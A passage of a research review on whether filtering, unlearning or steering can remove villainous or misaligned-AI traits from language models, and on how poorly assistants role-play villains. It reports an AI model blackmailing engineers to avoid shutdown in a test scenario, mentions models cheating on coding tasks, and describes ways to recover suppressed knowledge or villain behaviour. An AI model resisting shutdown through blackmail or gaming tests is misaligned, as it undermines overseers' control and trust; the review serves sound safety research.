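A personality test of about 8,000 multiple-choice questions gave a clearer sign of loss. Some of the questions measure the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. In one, a person asks an AI whether it is all right to destroy Fatme's business in revenge. Two answers are decent, and two recommend hacking and spreading rumours. The filtered base model chose dark-triad answers more often than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had not learned well how an AI system should behave, which moved its answers towards chance. Its answers were also closer to chance on ordinary traits such as agreeableness. Post-training removed most of these differences.

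If that explanation is right, a model that has read almost nothing about AIs has less idea of what an AI is like, so it guesses rather than behaving like a saintly one. But guessing can't explain the filtered model's answers to the misalignment questions, which moved away from 50%. One untested possibility is that it answered those questions using what it knew of conscientious people, and that this knowledge was less help with the questions about revenge and rumours.

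### Adding good machines

Developers can also keep the stories of misaligned machines and add stories of aligned ones. In the experiment, this worked much better than filtering, and combining the two added little. The base model chose the misaligned action 4% of the time with both methods and 9% with the added stories alone. After post-training, the combination did worse, at 16% compared with 13%. Tice and colleagues conclude that the small gains from filtering don't justify its complexity or the risk of removing useful text.

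Many of the aligned documents describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and then rejects it. They include the reasons deception or a grab for power is attractive, so the most effective text in the experiment contained some of what a filter for villains would delete. A model trained on these documents should better understand what a scheming AI might be thinking, which would help a novelist or an investigator as well as the developer.

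Two sets of stories about benevolent characters were much less effective than the documents written to match the test. One set consisted of 5,219 older stories to which a language model had added friendly AIs, including a steadfast companion for Huckleberry Finn. The other featured a virtuous being whose name was a special token. Most of a story about Huckleberry Finn concerns other people and the river, and the matched documents also had the advantage of resembling the test questions. The 9% result may therefore be due largely to practice, although the 6% on the textbook questions shows that the model learned more than particular answers.

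Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers in up to 96% of runs of an invented scenario in which they planned to shut it down. According to Euronews (2026), the company believes the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives some evidence that the behaviour came from pretraining and that post-training failed to discourage it. However, the company does not report training a model without the text about evil AIs, so it has not shown that this text was the cause.

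In one experiment, Anthropic cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by adding documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and stories of AIs behaving admirably. Anthropic says this material was very different from its tests, so practice is a less likely explanation than it is for the matched documents. But Anthropic added the two kinds of text together, so the result doesn't show what the stories would do by themselves.

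Another of the company's training sets was closer to the worried son's case: a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of this improved the model's own conduct as much as a set 28 times larger in which the AI faced temptation and explained why it resisted. To advise people well about a wrong they might commit, a model needs some understanding of why it tempts them. Removing that understanding could therefore rule out one of the better ways to make a model behave.

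### Repeating the test on a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a partial replication. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, another on 230,000 of the misaligned ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three copies to reason through math and coding problems, with no safety training.

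On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On more realistic tests, the pattern disappeared. In conversations, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third copy. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on misaligned documents did better than the one trained on aligned documents. When the copies had to carry out tasks, including coding problems they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

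OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make AI misbehaviour more prominent to the model, which could help it learn good conduct later. That would fit the surprising result of Tice and colleagues' experiment. But OpenAI tested only added documents, and nobody appears to have repeated the filtering.

Researchers have argued about the hypothesis for two years without settling how strong it is. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher whose writing helped to inspire the experiment, calls self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* accepts the basic idea but argues that the effect usually needs very prominent text and little or no later training against it. The organisation has a stake in the answer because it publishes scenarios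 about AI takeover. Tice and colleagues used one of these, *AI 2027*, as a source for their questions. OpenAI's results support the organisation's doubts about how long the effect lasts. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence on whether such effects survive post-training as mixed.

Tice and colleagues' post-training was a fairly weak test of this, because its safety examples mostly concerned users' harmful requests rather than an AI's deception or pursuit of power. A developer who trained directly against those behaviours might find the filter made no difference.

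### From machines to people

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing stories about evil machines, because the filter also removed neutral text about AI, from product news to lessons on neural networks. Losing any of that text might have affected the model's answers. The experiment also replaced about 46 billion tokens with pages the model had already seen. That much repetition probably does little harm in a corpus of 500 billion tokens, but the unfiltered model's training data had none. A cleaner comparison would remove only the stories of hostile machines and replace them with other fiction.

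The result is harder still to extend to human villains. No published experiment appears to have filtered manipulative or criminal people out of a training corpus. Doing so would probably help less than filtering out misaligned machines, since a model told that it is an AI is more likely to copy HAL than Iago. It would probably also do more harm, because the filter's rule, applied to people, would remove any page that contained both a word such as "man" or "woman" and a word such as "kills" or "deceives", including most novels and a large share of newspapers.

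Nobody tested whether the filtered model could follow a story about a bad machine. In *2001*, two astronauts shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL without being overheard, but HAL reads their lips through the window. A tester could describe the scene and ask each model what the astronauts think HAL knows and what HAL will do next, then repeat the questions with a treacherous human officer in HAL's place. If the filtered model did well with the officer and badly with the computer, it would have lost its knowledge of a stock character but kept its theory of mind. If it did badly with both, that would suggest its theory of mind had suffered too, though this would be surprising in a model that had read about so many human deceivers.

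Tice and colleagues released their models, so anyone could run this test now. The same test for human villains would require training new models. They put the cost of training each of their models at about $35,000, so a university could afford to train a matched pair, one with con men in its training data and one without. Writing a filter that could tell a con man from his victim would be harder.

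## Removing knowledge or traits from a finished model

Filtering villains out of the training text means training a new model, which takes a lot of computation to repeat every time a developer finds something else to remove. Unlearning starts from the finished model and needs far less. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) reports that pretraining a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters took more than 184,000 GPU-hours, while making the same model appear to forget the Harry Potter books took about one GPU-hour.

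Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. Researchers have tried to remove character traits and knowledge of a fictional world and technical fields from finished models, and the side effects differed in each case.

### Forgetting Harry Potter

Training a model on the Harry Potter books again and penalising it for each word it predicts correctly is a poor way to make it forget them, as Eldan and Russinovich explain. When Harry introduces himself with "Hello. My name is", the next word is "Harry", and penalising that prediction would damage the model's understanding of "my name is" rather than its memory of the books. Penalising "Ron" as the name of Harry's best friend would mostly make the model predict "Hermione" instead.

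They decided instead to train the model towards the words that a model without the books would predict, which they estimated in two ways. GPT-4 went through the text and listed about 1,500 distinctive terms with ordinary substitutes, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch. With the substitutes in place, the original model's own predictions became fairly generic. The researchers also trained a copy of the model further on the books, which exaggerated its knowledge of them. A word that the copy favoured more strongly than the original did probably came from the books, so they lowered its score:

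target score = original score − 5 × max(0, copy's score − original score)

In an invented example, the original model scores "magic" at 10 and "art" at 7 as the next word after "Harry Potter studies", while the copy scores them at 12 and 7. The formula lowers "magic" to 0 and leaves "art" at 7, so "art" becomes the target. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model to produce such targets when given the unaltered text. It learned to continue the sentence as if Harry were any other person, and the probability of "magic" fell from 22% to almost zero.

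On 300 prompts meant to draw out knowledge of the books, the model's familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Its average on seven general benchmarks fell from 61.9% to 60.5%, with a small loss on every one. After 20 of the 120 training steps, familiarity had already fallen to 0.040 and the benchmark average had not changed, so the general loss came later, while the researchers were removing the last traces.

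The model generated false details in place of the removed facts. Its output described Harry's two best friends as a talking cat and a dragon, and Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) gives an example in which the model's output stated that no book series called "Harry Potter" existed. The small models trained without medical text made similar confident errors.

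### What the model still knew

Eldan and Russinovich released the model and invited others to look for knowledge that remained. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, suspected that the familiarity score overstated how much the model had forgotten, because it measures whether the model produces names that the training had taught it to avoid. They wrote trivia questions to test the model instead. The unlearned model did nearly as well as the original on questions with two possible answers, and slightly better on questions needing a short answer. Probes of its internal state recovered the answers to easy questions as accurately as probes of the original did.

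The evidence from other languages is mixed. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that asking in Russian easily drew out facts about Harry Potter after unlearning. Lynch and colleagues found that the unlearned model was still less familiar with the books than the original model in both Russian and Spanish, but the original was so weak in those languages that the comparison is not very informative.

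Lynch and colleagues also found that the model had become less familiar with English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films, which nobody had meant to remove. The unlearning had therefore left some of the target knowledge in place while damaging related knowledge. A similar attempt to remove knowledge of con men could stop a model from producing their patter, but leave it able to answer questions about their methods and make it worse at writing about honest salesmen.

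This is the unlearning experiment closest to removing fictional characters, and the books include a famous villain, Lord Voldemort. But Eldan and Russinovich describe their aim as breaking the link between names such as "Harry Potter" and ideas such as "magic". A model that no longer connects Voldemort with murder could presumably still write a murderous wizard with another name. They asked the model for a short story in the style of Harry Potter, and the story began with a dark and stormy night. But they were checking for traces of the books and did not judge the story's quality.

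The method would be hard to apply to villains in general. Eldan and Russinovich expect trouble with non-fiction, which has fewer unique terms and more abstract ideas, and writing about con men has no distinctive terms comparable to "Hogwarts". A developer could replace each fraudulent line with what an honest caller would say, but that might make matters worse, because the model would learn to continue a con man's opening with an honest man's next sentence. An office worker who asked about the finance director's email could then get an answer from a model trained to treat such messages as innocent.

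### Unlearning attacks on computers

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to remove dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Their benchmark includes 2,225 multiple-choice questions on attacking computers, arranged by the stages of an attack: gathering information about the target, finding a weakness and preparing a way to use it, breaking in, and keeping control afterwards. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) reports about 1,990 of these questions in a later version.

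About two-thirds of the questions concern weaknesses and how to exploit them. They require the model to read machine code, review functions and analyze network traffic. A defender looking for a weakness to fix has to read the same code as an attacker looking for one to exploit. None of the listed categories covers tricking an employee into revealing a password, so the benchmark tests a villain's technical skills but not his ability to deceive people in conversation.

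The unlearning method works on the model's internal state, not on its choice of words. Li and colleagues call it CUT in the March 2024 version of the paper, and later papers use a variant called RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss is small when the model's state on hazardous text has moved a long way in a chosen direction. To find the direction, Li and colleagues gave the original model the sentence "You are a novice at penetration testing" and the same sentence with "an expert", and subtracted the second internal state from the first. In symbols, with M for the original model's state on a text x, M′ for the updated model's state, h for the direction and c for the size of the push:

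forget loss = average of ‖M′(x) − (M(x) + c × h)‖², over hazardous texts

retain loss = average of ‖M′(x) − M(x)‖², over harmless texts

The retain loss grows as the model's state on harmless text drifts from where it started, and α sets the weight of this loss. Training needs both losses because the forget loss alone could scramble the model's state on every text, and the retain loss alone would be lowest if nothing changed.

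The table shows how two open models did before and after. Guessing again scores 25%.

| Test (% correct) | Zephyr-7B, before | Zephyr-7B, after | Yi-34B, before | Yi-34B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, attacks on computers | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| MMLU, computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU, college computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
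| MMLU, college biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| MMLU, all 57 subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |

Both models fell almost to the level of random guessing on the attack questions and lost 1.5 and 3.9 points on MMLU overall. They lost much more in neighbouring subjects. Yi-34B fell by 38 points in computer security, more than twice its fall on the attack questions, although its computer security score had also started higher. Both models ended up close to guessing in virology. The computer security test has only 100 questions, so Zephyr's 13-point drop there could be partly due to chance, but Yi's drop is too large for that.

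This is the most direct measurement of how much unlearning can harm defenders. Li and colleagues had listed "Ransomware is a type of malware" as an example of basic knowledge to keep, and they acknowledge that the method removed too much knowledge of that kind. They suggest giving ordinary users the unlearned model and letting approved security professionals use the original. That would help a bank's fraud team more than the worried son, who has no credentials to show. They also decided not to unlearn chemistry, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the drawbacks.

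The same paper also reports an experiment that tested the precision of unlearning on three harmless subjects: law, economics and physics. Unlearning international and professional law reduced Zephyr's jurisprudence score from 71.3% to 32.4% and its MMLU average by nearly eight points. Unlearning economics reduced its econometrics score from 45.6% to 36.8%. Unlearning physics barely affected mathematics, which fell from 34.6% to 33.5%, but the model had been so poor at mathematics that it had little to lose. Manipulation is probably more like law than physics because, like law, it consists largely of ordinary words and ideas about what people intend. Removing it would therefore probably damage the model's knowledge of the psychology of persuasion, as unlearning law damaged its knowledge of jurisprudence.

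### How far the damage spreads

Two neighbouring subjects give only a rough idea of where the losses lie. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, built a much finer test around the topics in WMDP's biology questions. They used Wikipedia to find articles at increasing distances from each topic, and had a language model write questions about them, 352,961 in all. For the 2001 anthrax attacks, the nearest article is on turning anthrax into a weapon, and by the seventh the list has reached a data leak at a genetic testing company. They then plot a curve:

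ripple at distance x = average of (accuracy before − accuracy after), over topics at distance x

Rinberg and colleagues drew this curve for eight unlearning methods, including RMU, applied to an open model with 8 billion parameters. All eight did the most damage close to the target and less further away. With ELM, performance recovered smoothly with distance, while two other methods caused steep losses across the whole range. In earlier evaluations on MMLU, the same methods had shown only minimal harm. The curves looked nearly the same on three other base models, so the choice of method seems to matter more than the choice of model.

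They also found that the models did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on differently worded questions about the same topics. Unlearning had apparently impaired the models' responses to the original phrasing more than their knowledge of the ideas, so a developer who looked only at the WMDP score would think the model had forgotten more than it had.

Someone could use the same software to start from "confidence trick" and move outwards through sales techniques to ordinary tact. But Wikipedia articles are close together when they share a subject. An article on white lies at dinner parties might be far from one on invoice fraud, even if a model uses the same ability to track false beliefs to understand both. A ripple curve would therefore show damage to knowledge about swindling more readily than damage to a skill used in both swindling and tact.

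*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) looked for failures without deciding in advance how far from the removed knowledge to search. It searched for harmless prompts that the original model answered well but for which the unlearned model's answers got the lowest possible score. One such prompt, given to a model unlearned with RMU, asked how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry. A model unlearned by another method repeated the word "here" when asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible. The researchers picked these examples because the answers were bad, so the examples don't show how often such failures occur.

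More recent methods lower average scores less. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and redirects its internal state while it answers. On Zephyr-7B, this lowered accuracy on the attack questions from 43.1% to 26.5% and the MMLU average from 58.9% to 58.1%. CUT lowered the same model's MMLU average by about twice as much, but it was also removing biology. Neither average measures the effect on computer security separately. The new method also leaves the knowledge in the weights, so it is closer to suppression than removal.

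### Finding a direction for evil

A developer who worries about a model's propensities might prefer to weaken a trait and leave its knowledge alone. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed a way of doing this in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe the procedure and test it further. To find the direction for "evil", the researchers write five pairs of instructions, one in each pair telling the model to be malicious and the other telling it not to be. The model answers 20 questions under each instruction. The researchers average its internal state over the words of its answers and subtract:

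evil direction = average state when told to be evil − average state when told not to be

Adding this direction to the model's state makes the model more malicious, and subtracting it makes the model less so, as with the steering in the 4chan experiment.

The procedure finds the direction for evil by asking the model to play a villain. The direction may therefore represent villainous acting as much as any real inclination to do harm, and subtracting it could make the model worse at writing a novelist's con man as well as reducing the assistant's bad behaviour. Izawa and colleagues did not test this, but a researcher could easily do so by subtracting the direction while the model writes Iago's part and asking readers whether he had become less convincing.

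Steering too hard against a trait made the model's answers less coherent, and steering towards an extreme trait did so sooner and more sharply. Yet MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six traits tested, including evil, even at strengths where the writing had become incoherent. The exception was hallucination, or making things up. A multiple-choice exam like MMLU probably misses the problem because the model only has to produce a letter, whereas a scene in a novel needs hundreds of sentences that make sense together.

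Some of this damage comes from where in the model the researchers steer. Izawa and colleagues traced the traits mainly to three attention heads in a single layer of each of the two models they studied. Steering only those heads controlled the traits with much less loss of coherence.

Other steering experiments also suggest that the loss of capability depends on the method. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one way of steering a 70-billion-parameter model towards honesty lowered its MMLU score by 16 points. The method corrected any token whose internal state fell on the dishonest side of a boundary, which included a lot of neutral text. Another method kept the score within about three points of the original. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered 11 models along directions for moral concerns and found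 losses of at most 2.25 points at the strengths used in its main experiments. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tried 50 behaviours and found that steering worked much better on some kinds than on others, so a result for evil may not hold for flattery, for example.

### Steering during training

A developer can also add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Suppose a company must fine-tune a model on conversations that would teach it to flatter users. Adding the flattery vector shifts the model's internal state towards flattery, so training needs to change the weights less to produce it. When the company removes the vector, less of the trait should remain.

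*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi recommended this approach because it preserved MMLU scores. It plausibly harms the model's abilities less because the finished model writes without interference, whereas steering during use shifts its state at every word. But it limits a trait that new training would add, and would not remove the knowledge of villains a model had learned in pretraining.

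Tang and colleagues tested steering on three models, for flattery and making things up but not for evil. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs, and the writing stayed coherent. Without steering, the fine-tuning data raised the traits to between 89% and 100% on a scale of trait expression, and even the strongest steering left them between 28% and 95%.

The side effects appeared in refusals, which MMLU does not measure. On one model, steering against invention reduced the success of harmful requests on a standard test from 72.3% to 4.4%. The tendency to invent things, which was the intended target, fell much less, to 77.3%. The unintended drop was welcome, and it may largely have repaired damage that the fine-tuning data had done. Steering against flattery had smaller, mixed effects. On one model, it raised the success of harmful requests from 8.2% to 11.9% on one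 test and lowered it from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another. Each figure comes from a single run.

None of these experiments reports a separate score for writing fiction or understanding people. *The Assistant Axis*, which limits how far a model's internal state can drift from its usual assistant character, comes closest. Its tests of general ability include EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, but the paper's comparison of different limits averages that score with scores for following instructions, factual knowledge and school mathematics.

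### Losses beside the boundary

The three kinds of removal would affect a model's knowledge and portrayal of Iago differently. Unlearning *Othello* might remove the handkerchief, the names and perhaps some knowledge of Venice, but the model could still write a treacherous officer in another play. Unlearning manipulation as a field would target knowledge of how Iago manipulates a jealous man, which the psychology student wants explained and the worried son needs someone to recognise. Weakening evil as a trait might leave all of that knowledge in place but make Iago himself milder or less coherent. The measured losses can't simply be ranked, because the experiments used different models and looked for different losses. The largest documented harm to people with honest reasons for wanting the knowledge was in the technical field, where researchers also examined neighbouring subjects most closely.

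The two-part loss in CUT helps to explain why the harm is concentrated there. A page on defending a network uses many of the same words as a page on attacking one, so training that disturbs the model's state on pages about attack is likely to disturb it on pages about defence too. The retain loss could prevent this only if the harmless texts included pages on defence, but Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia articles. They had also collected harmless texts on biology and computing, but the method worked better without them, because text too close to the target taught the model what it was supposed to forget. A developer removing knowledge of con men would face the same choice about whether to include a bank's fraud warnings in the harmless texts.

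Averaging then hides the damage, as in the invented test of explaining fraud. If MMLU's 57 subjects counted equally, Yi-34B's 38-point loss in computer security would lower the overall score by only 0.7 points. MMLU has no subject on fraud or manipulation, so a model could lose most of what it knew about them with little or no change in its score.

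## Deployed models asked to play villains

A novelist who wants a speech for a con man will probably ask a commercial assistant. No developer appears to have reported removing knowledge of villains from such a model, but developers do train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that assistants play bad characters poorly, and attributes this to safety training. The finding is fairly clear, but the paper's evidence about the cause is weak, and most of the better evidence comes from later work.

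### Eight hundred characters

The test uses scenes from well-known novels. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted the characters into four moral levels and labelled their personality traits. Yi and colleagues then chose 200 characters from each level. The levels include moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean, the reformed convict in *Les Misérables*, and villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon, the sadistic boy king in *Game of Thrones*.

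Each assistant received a prompt telling it that it was an expert actor, followed by the character's profile and a description of the scene, which it had to continue in character. A language model acting as judge then looked for places where the performance didn't fit the profile and gave each a deduction from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score is:

S = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × Dm + 0.15 × T

D is the sum of the deductions, Dm is the largest single deduction, and T is the number of turns in which the character speaks. A character with one deduction of 4 points over six turns scores 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 3.5. The last term compensates for the extra chances of error in a longer scene.

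| Moral level | Share of characters in the full collection | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 27.5% | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.6% | 2.62 |

Scores drop most, by 0.43 points, between flawed but good characters and egoists, who put their own interests first but don't necessarily wish anyone harm. They fall only another 0.09 between egoists and villains. The assistants' difficulty therefore seems to start with selfishness, and malice seems to add little.

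The average scores for paragons and villains differ by 0.59 points. A single one-point deduction lowers an otherwise faultless performance's score by 0.6, so the average villain was only slightly less faithful to his profile than the average hero. But the decline was consistent whether the prompt addressed the assistant as the character or as someone playing the character, and letting models reason before answering did not help.

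### How scheming became shouting

One of the paper's examples shows what a weak villain looks like. Maeve, a queen and master manipulator, wants to get into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. In the original novel, she takes the shapes of two other women and tries to seduce him, but he refuses because she is his brother's wife.

Claude Opus 4.1, with its reasoning mode on, wrote this scene as a shouting match. Maeve calls Erawan an "arrogant fool", and he threatens to send her back in pieces. She tells him where a key is, though a manipulator would have demanded something in return. The judge deducted 16 points across the two characters. GLM-4.6, the model with the best villain scores, wrote a wary exchange of smiles and hints and lost 8 points. If Maeve had six turns in each version, she would score 3.5 in GLM-4.6's version and 1.4 in Claude's.

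Yi and colleagues report that this failure was common. It is a serious problem for a novelist, because a schemer who loses his temper can't deceive anybody. Iago, for example, couldn't use the handkerchief to trick Othello if he shouted his accusation at him.

The paper suggests that safety training penalises deceptive language more heavily than plain aggression, so the model uses aggression instead. That is plausible, but the example also raises doubts about the judge. It deducted 4 points from GLM-4.6 because its Maeve impersonated Erawan's brother, which the judge considered reckless and slightly out of character, even though the novelist also had her impersonate people.

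### The case against safety training

The paper's first argument for its explanation is that assistants did worst on traits that safety training discourages. Negative traits such as cruelty received an average penalty of 3.41, compared with 3.23 for neutral traits and 3.16 for positive ones. Among villains, the penalty was 3.55 for "Hypocritical", 3.54 for "Deceitful" and 3.52 for "Selfish".

But "Loyal" had a penalty of 3.74 among villains, well above 3.39 for "Manipulative". Only 23 of the villains were loyal, so that figure is imprecise. Yet loyalty also had the largest penalty of the ten most common traits at each of the other levels, including 3.43 among 110 moral paragons. Developers don't train assistants to avoid loyalty, so something else must make it hard to play. Perhaps loyal characters are hard to play because the model has to keep track of what they owe to whom.

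Penalties varied far more between individual characters than between kinds of trait. Kate in *East of Eden* and Lilith in *City of Glass* are both labelled malicious, cruel, selfish and manipulative, but Kate's average penalty was 3.70 and Lilith's was 1.89. The scene, or the way the profile was written, may matter more than how wicked the character is.

The second argument is that models known for strict safety training did especially badly. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were near the top of a public ranking of chatbots but came 16th and 10th out of 18 as villains. However, Grok 4, which has no such reputation, scored 2.54, just below Claude Sonnet 4.5's 2.56. DeepSeek-V3 (2.41) and Qwen3-Max (2.33) scored lowest. Qwen3-Max and Grok 4 also had the largest drops at the step to egoists. Yi and colleagues did not measure how much safety training any model had received, so this argument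 relies on the models' reputations, which match the scores only loosely.

Assistants might also play villains badly because villains are rarer in their training data, but rarity can't explain most of the decline. Villains made up only 2.6% of the characters in the full collection, and if other fiction is similar, models train on much less speech from villains than from other types of character. But egoists were more common than paragons in the same collection and still scored half a point lower.

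The most direct test of the explanation is to compare the same model before and after that training, which Yi and colleagues did not do.

### One model at three stages

*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes something close to that comparison with OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers released versions from several stages of post-training. The first version had been fine-tuned on example conversations. The second had also had preference training by direct preference optimisation, and the third had further training on tasks whose answers a program can check.

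Each version played scenes with three characters, and GPT-4o judged the results. The table compares scenes that had at most one immoral character with scenes that had two or three. Higher scores are better.

| Stage of post-training | Fidelity to profiles, mostly moral cast | Fidelity to profiles, mostly immoral cast | Storyline quality, mostly immoral cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example conversations | 15.88 | 13.44 | 26.66 |
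| Then preference training | 16.67 | 7.01 | 39.95 |
| Then checkable tasks | 15.24 | 7.58 | 42.72 |

Before preference training, the difference in fidelity between mostly immoral casts and other casts was small enough to be due to chance. Afterwards, fidelity had fallen by nearly half for the mostly immoral casts and had barely changed for the others. The storylines also improved a great deal, so a novelist using the later model would get smoother scenes but less faithful villains.

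This is much better evidence than a ranking of different companies' models, because the versions share the same pretraining. It still doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, since preference training rewards whatever the chosen answers have in common, which may include a pleasant tone or a tidy ending as well as harmlessness. The evidence also comes from only one model. Jun and colleagues add that immoral profiles contain more conflict and manipulation, which may be harder to write regardless of training.

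They also tested five open models on 211 characters, roughly half of them immoral, and all five did worse on the immoral ones. To check that morality was responsible, they had a language model rewrite good characters as bad ones. In the multi-character scenes, the average score of one large Qwen model fell from 38.06 to 15.89. That drop probably exaggerates the effect, because the same model scored 29.66 with characters who had been immoral from the start. The rewriting may have left some profiles incoherent. Changing only the character's goals lowered the score to 25.95, which is more convincing evidence because the edit was smaller.

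In Jun and colleagues' tests, models played invented characters about as well as famous ones when the profiles were equally detailed. This matters because *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) suggests that memorised names may have raised models' scores on earlier role-play tests. A model asked to play Joffrey can draw on what it has read about him, but it has read nothing about the novelist's con man.

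### Recovering the villain without retraining

If an assistant still has the ability to play villains, it should be possible to bring the ability out without teaching the model anything. Jun and colleagues did this by running the model twice for each word. One run uses the character's full profile. The other uses a cleaned profile, from which they have removed the parts that a classifier judged immoral. They then combine the scores that the two runs give to each possible next word:

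new score = full-profile score + α × (full-profile score − cleaned-profile score)

The method amplifies whatever the immoral parts of the profile contribute. The number α sets the strength of this effect, and they used 1. In an invented example, a widow asks the con man whether she should call her daughter first. With the full profile, the model scores "Yes" at 6 and "No" at 5, so he gives the honest answer. With the cleaned profile, it scores "Yes" at 7 and "No" at 2. The formula gives 6 + (6 − 7) = 5 for "Yes" and 5 + (5 − 2) = 8 for "No", so the con man now tells her not to call.

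Fidelity in the mostly immoral scenes rose from 6.39 to 14.38 on Qwen3-8B and from 15.78 to 24.38 on Mistral-Small. Scores for the mostly moral scenes changed little. Instructing Qwen3-8B to stay in character helped much less, raising the overall score for immoral casts from 18.88 to 19.70 and lowering it for moral ones.

Three people also rated a sample of the scenes from 1 to 5. For the immoral characters, the new method raised the average from 2.69 to 3.25 on a Qwen model but only from 3.39 to 3.47 on Mistral-Small. Only one person rated each scene, so the difference on Mistral-Small means very little.

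Playing villains better produced little additional dangerous text. A safety classifier flagged 0.69% of the immoral characters' lines on Qwen3-8B, up from 0.30%, and 0.50% on Mistral-Small, up from 0.22%. But the classifier judged each line separately, with the earlier lines as context. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that this would miss persuasion that builds up over a long conversation, as a con man's usually does.

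The method left the models' weights unchanged, so the models must already have had the ability it brought out. This is strong evidence that the ability was suppressed in these two models, though a gap between good and bad characters remained in the overall scores. A novelist could not easily use the method with a commercial assistant, because it requires access to the scores the model uses to choose each word.

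### Ordinary people who behave too well

Assistants also soften characters who aren't villains. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on nearly 24,000 dilemmas in which a character's role conflicts with conventional ethics. For example, a trade compliance officer must decide whether to report a minor problem that could delay an urgent shipment. The model chooses an action in character and gives its reasons.

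Twelve of the 17 models chose the role's values less than half the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 13% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 59%. Making the dilemmas more difficult barely changed the results. The low rates fit the drop that Yi and colleagues found for egoist characters, because many of these choices involve putting profit or convenience ahead of a rule.

Some of the ethical choices may be good acting, however. GPT-4o wrote each role's values to conflict with conventional ethics, but many real compliance officers would report the problem. A model that has its officer report it may be portraying the job more accurately than the assigned values do.

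Lai and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models on answers that put the role first. The models became more willing to follow their roles, with no loss in general reasoning or in other role-play. Fine-tuning can teach a model something new as well as uncover what it already knows, so this result is weaker evidence of suppression than the experiment that changed no weights. But it suggests a practical remedy for a developer who wants a separate model for fiction.

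### Conflict before and after post-training

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *Narrative Flattening* why switching to a base model might disappoint the novelist. They had a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue the openings of 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker* at four stages, first as a base model and then after each of three kinds of post-training. A classifier then labelled the main emotion in each sentence.

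| Who wrote the continuation | Conflict | Surprise or curiosity | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original author | 20% | 21% | 29% |
| Base model | 47% | 33% | 13% |
| Fully post-trained model | 7.5% | 13% | 45% |

The base model put conflict into nearly half its sentences, more than twice the human rate. Post-training brought the rate down to the human level and then below it. Sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable after the first stage of post-training, so post-training did not mute every emotion equally. Only the post-trained models received an instruction to continue the story, so part of the change at the first stage may come from the different prompt format.

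The overcorrection may be unusually strong in OLMo. In three other model families, the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity fell from 55–68% in the base models to 33–39% in the finished ones, only a little below the human figure of 41%.

This seems inconsistent with the quarrel between Maeve and Erawan, where a post-trained model wrote too much open conflict. The tasks were different, though, because Claude had a profile describing a cruel queen and the OLMo models had only the opening of a literary story. The result still casts some doubt on the idea that safety training causes the shouting. A base model that fills its stories with conflict might have made Maeve and Erawan shout even sooner, but nobody appears to have tested one on that scene.

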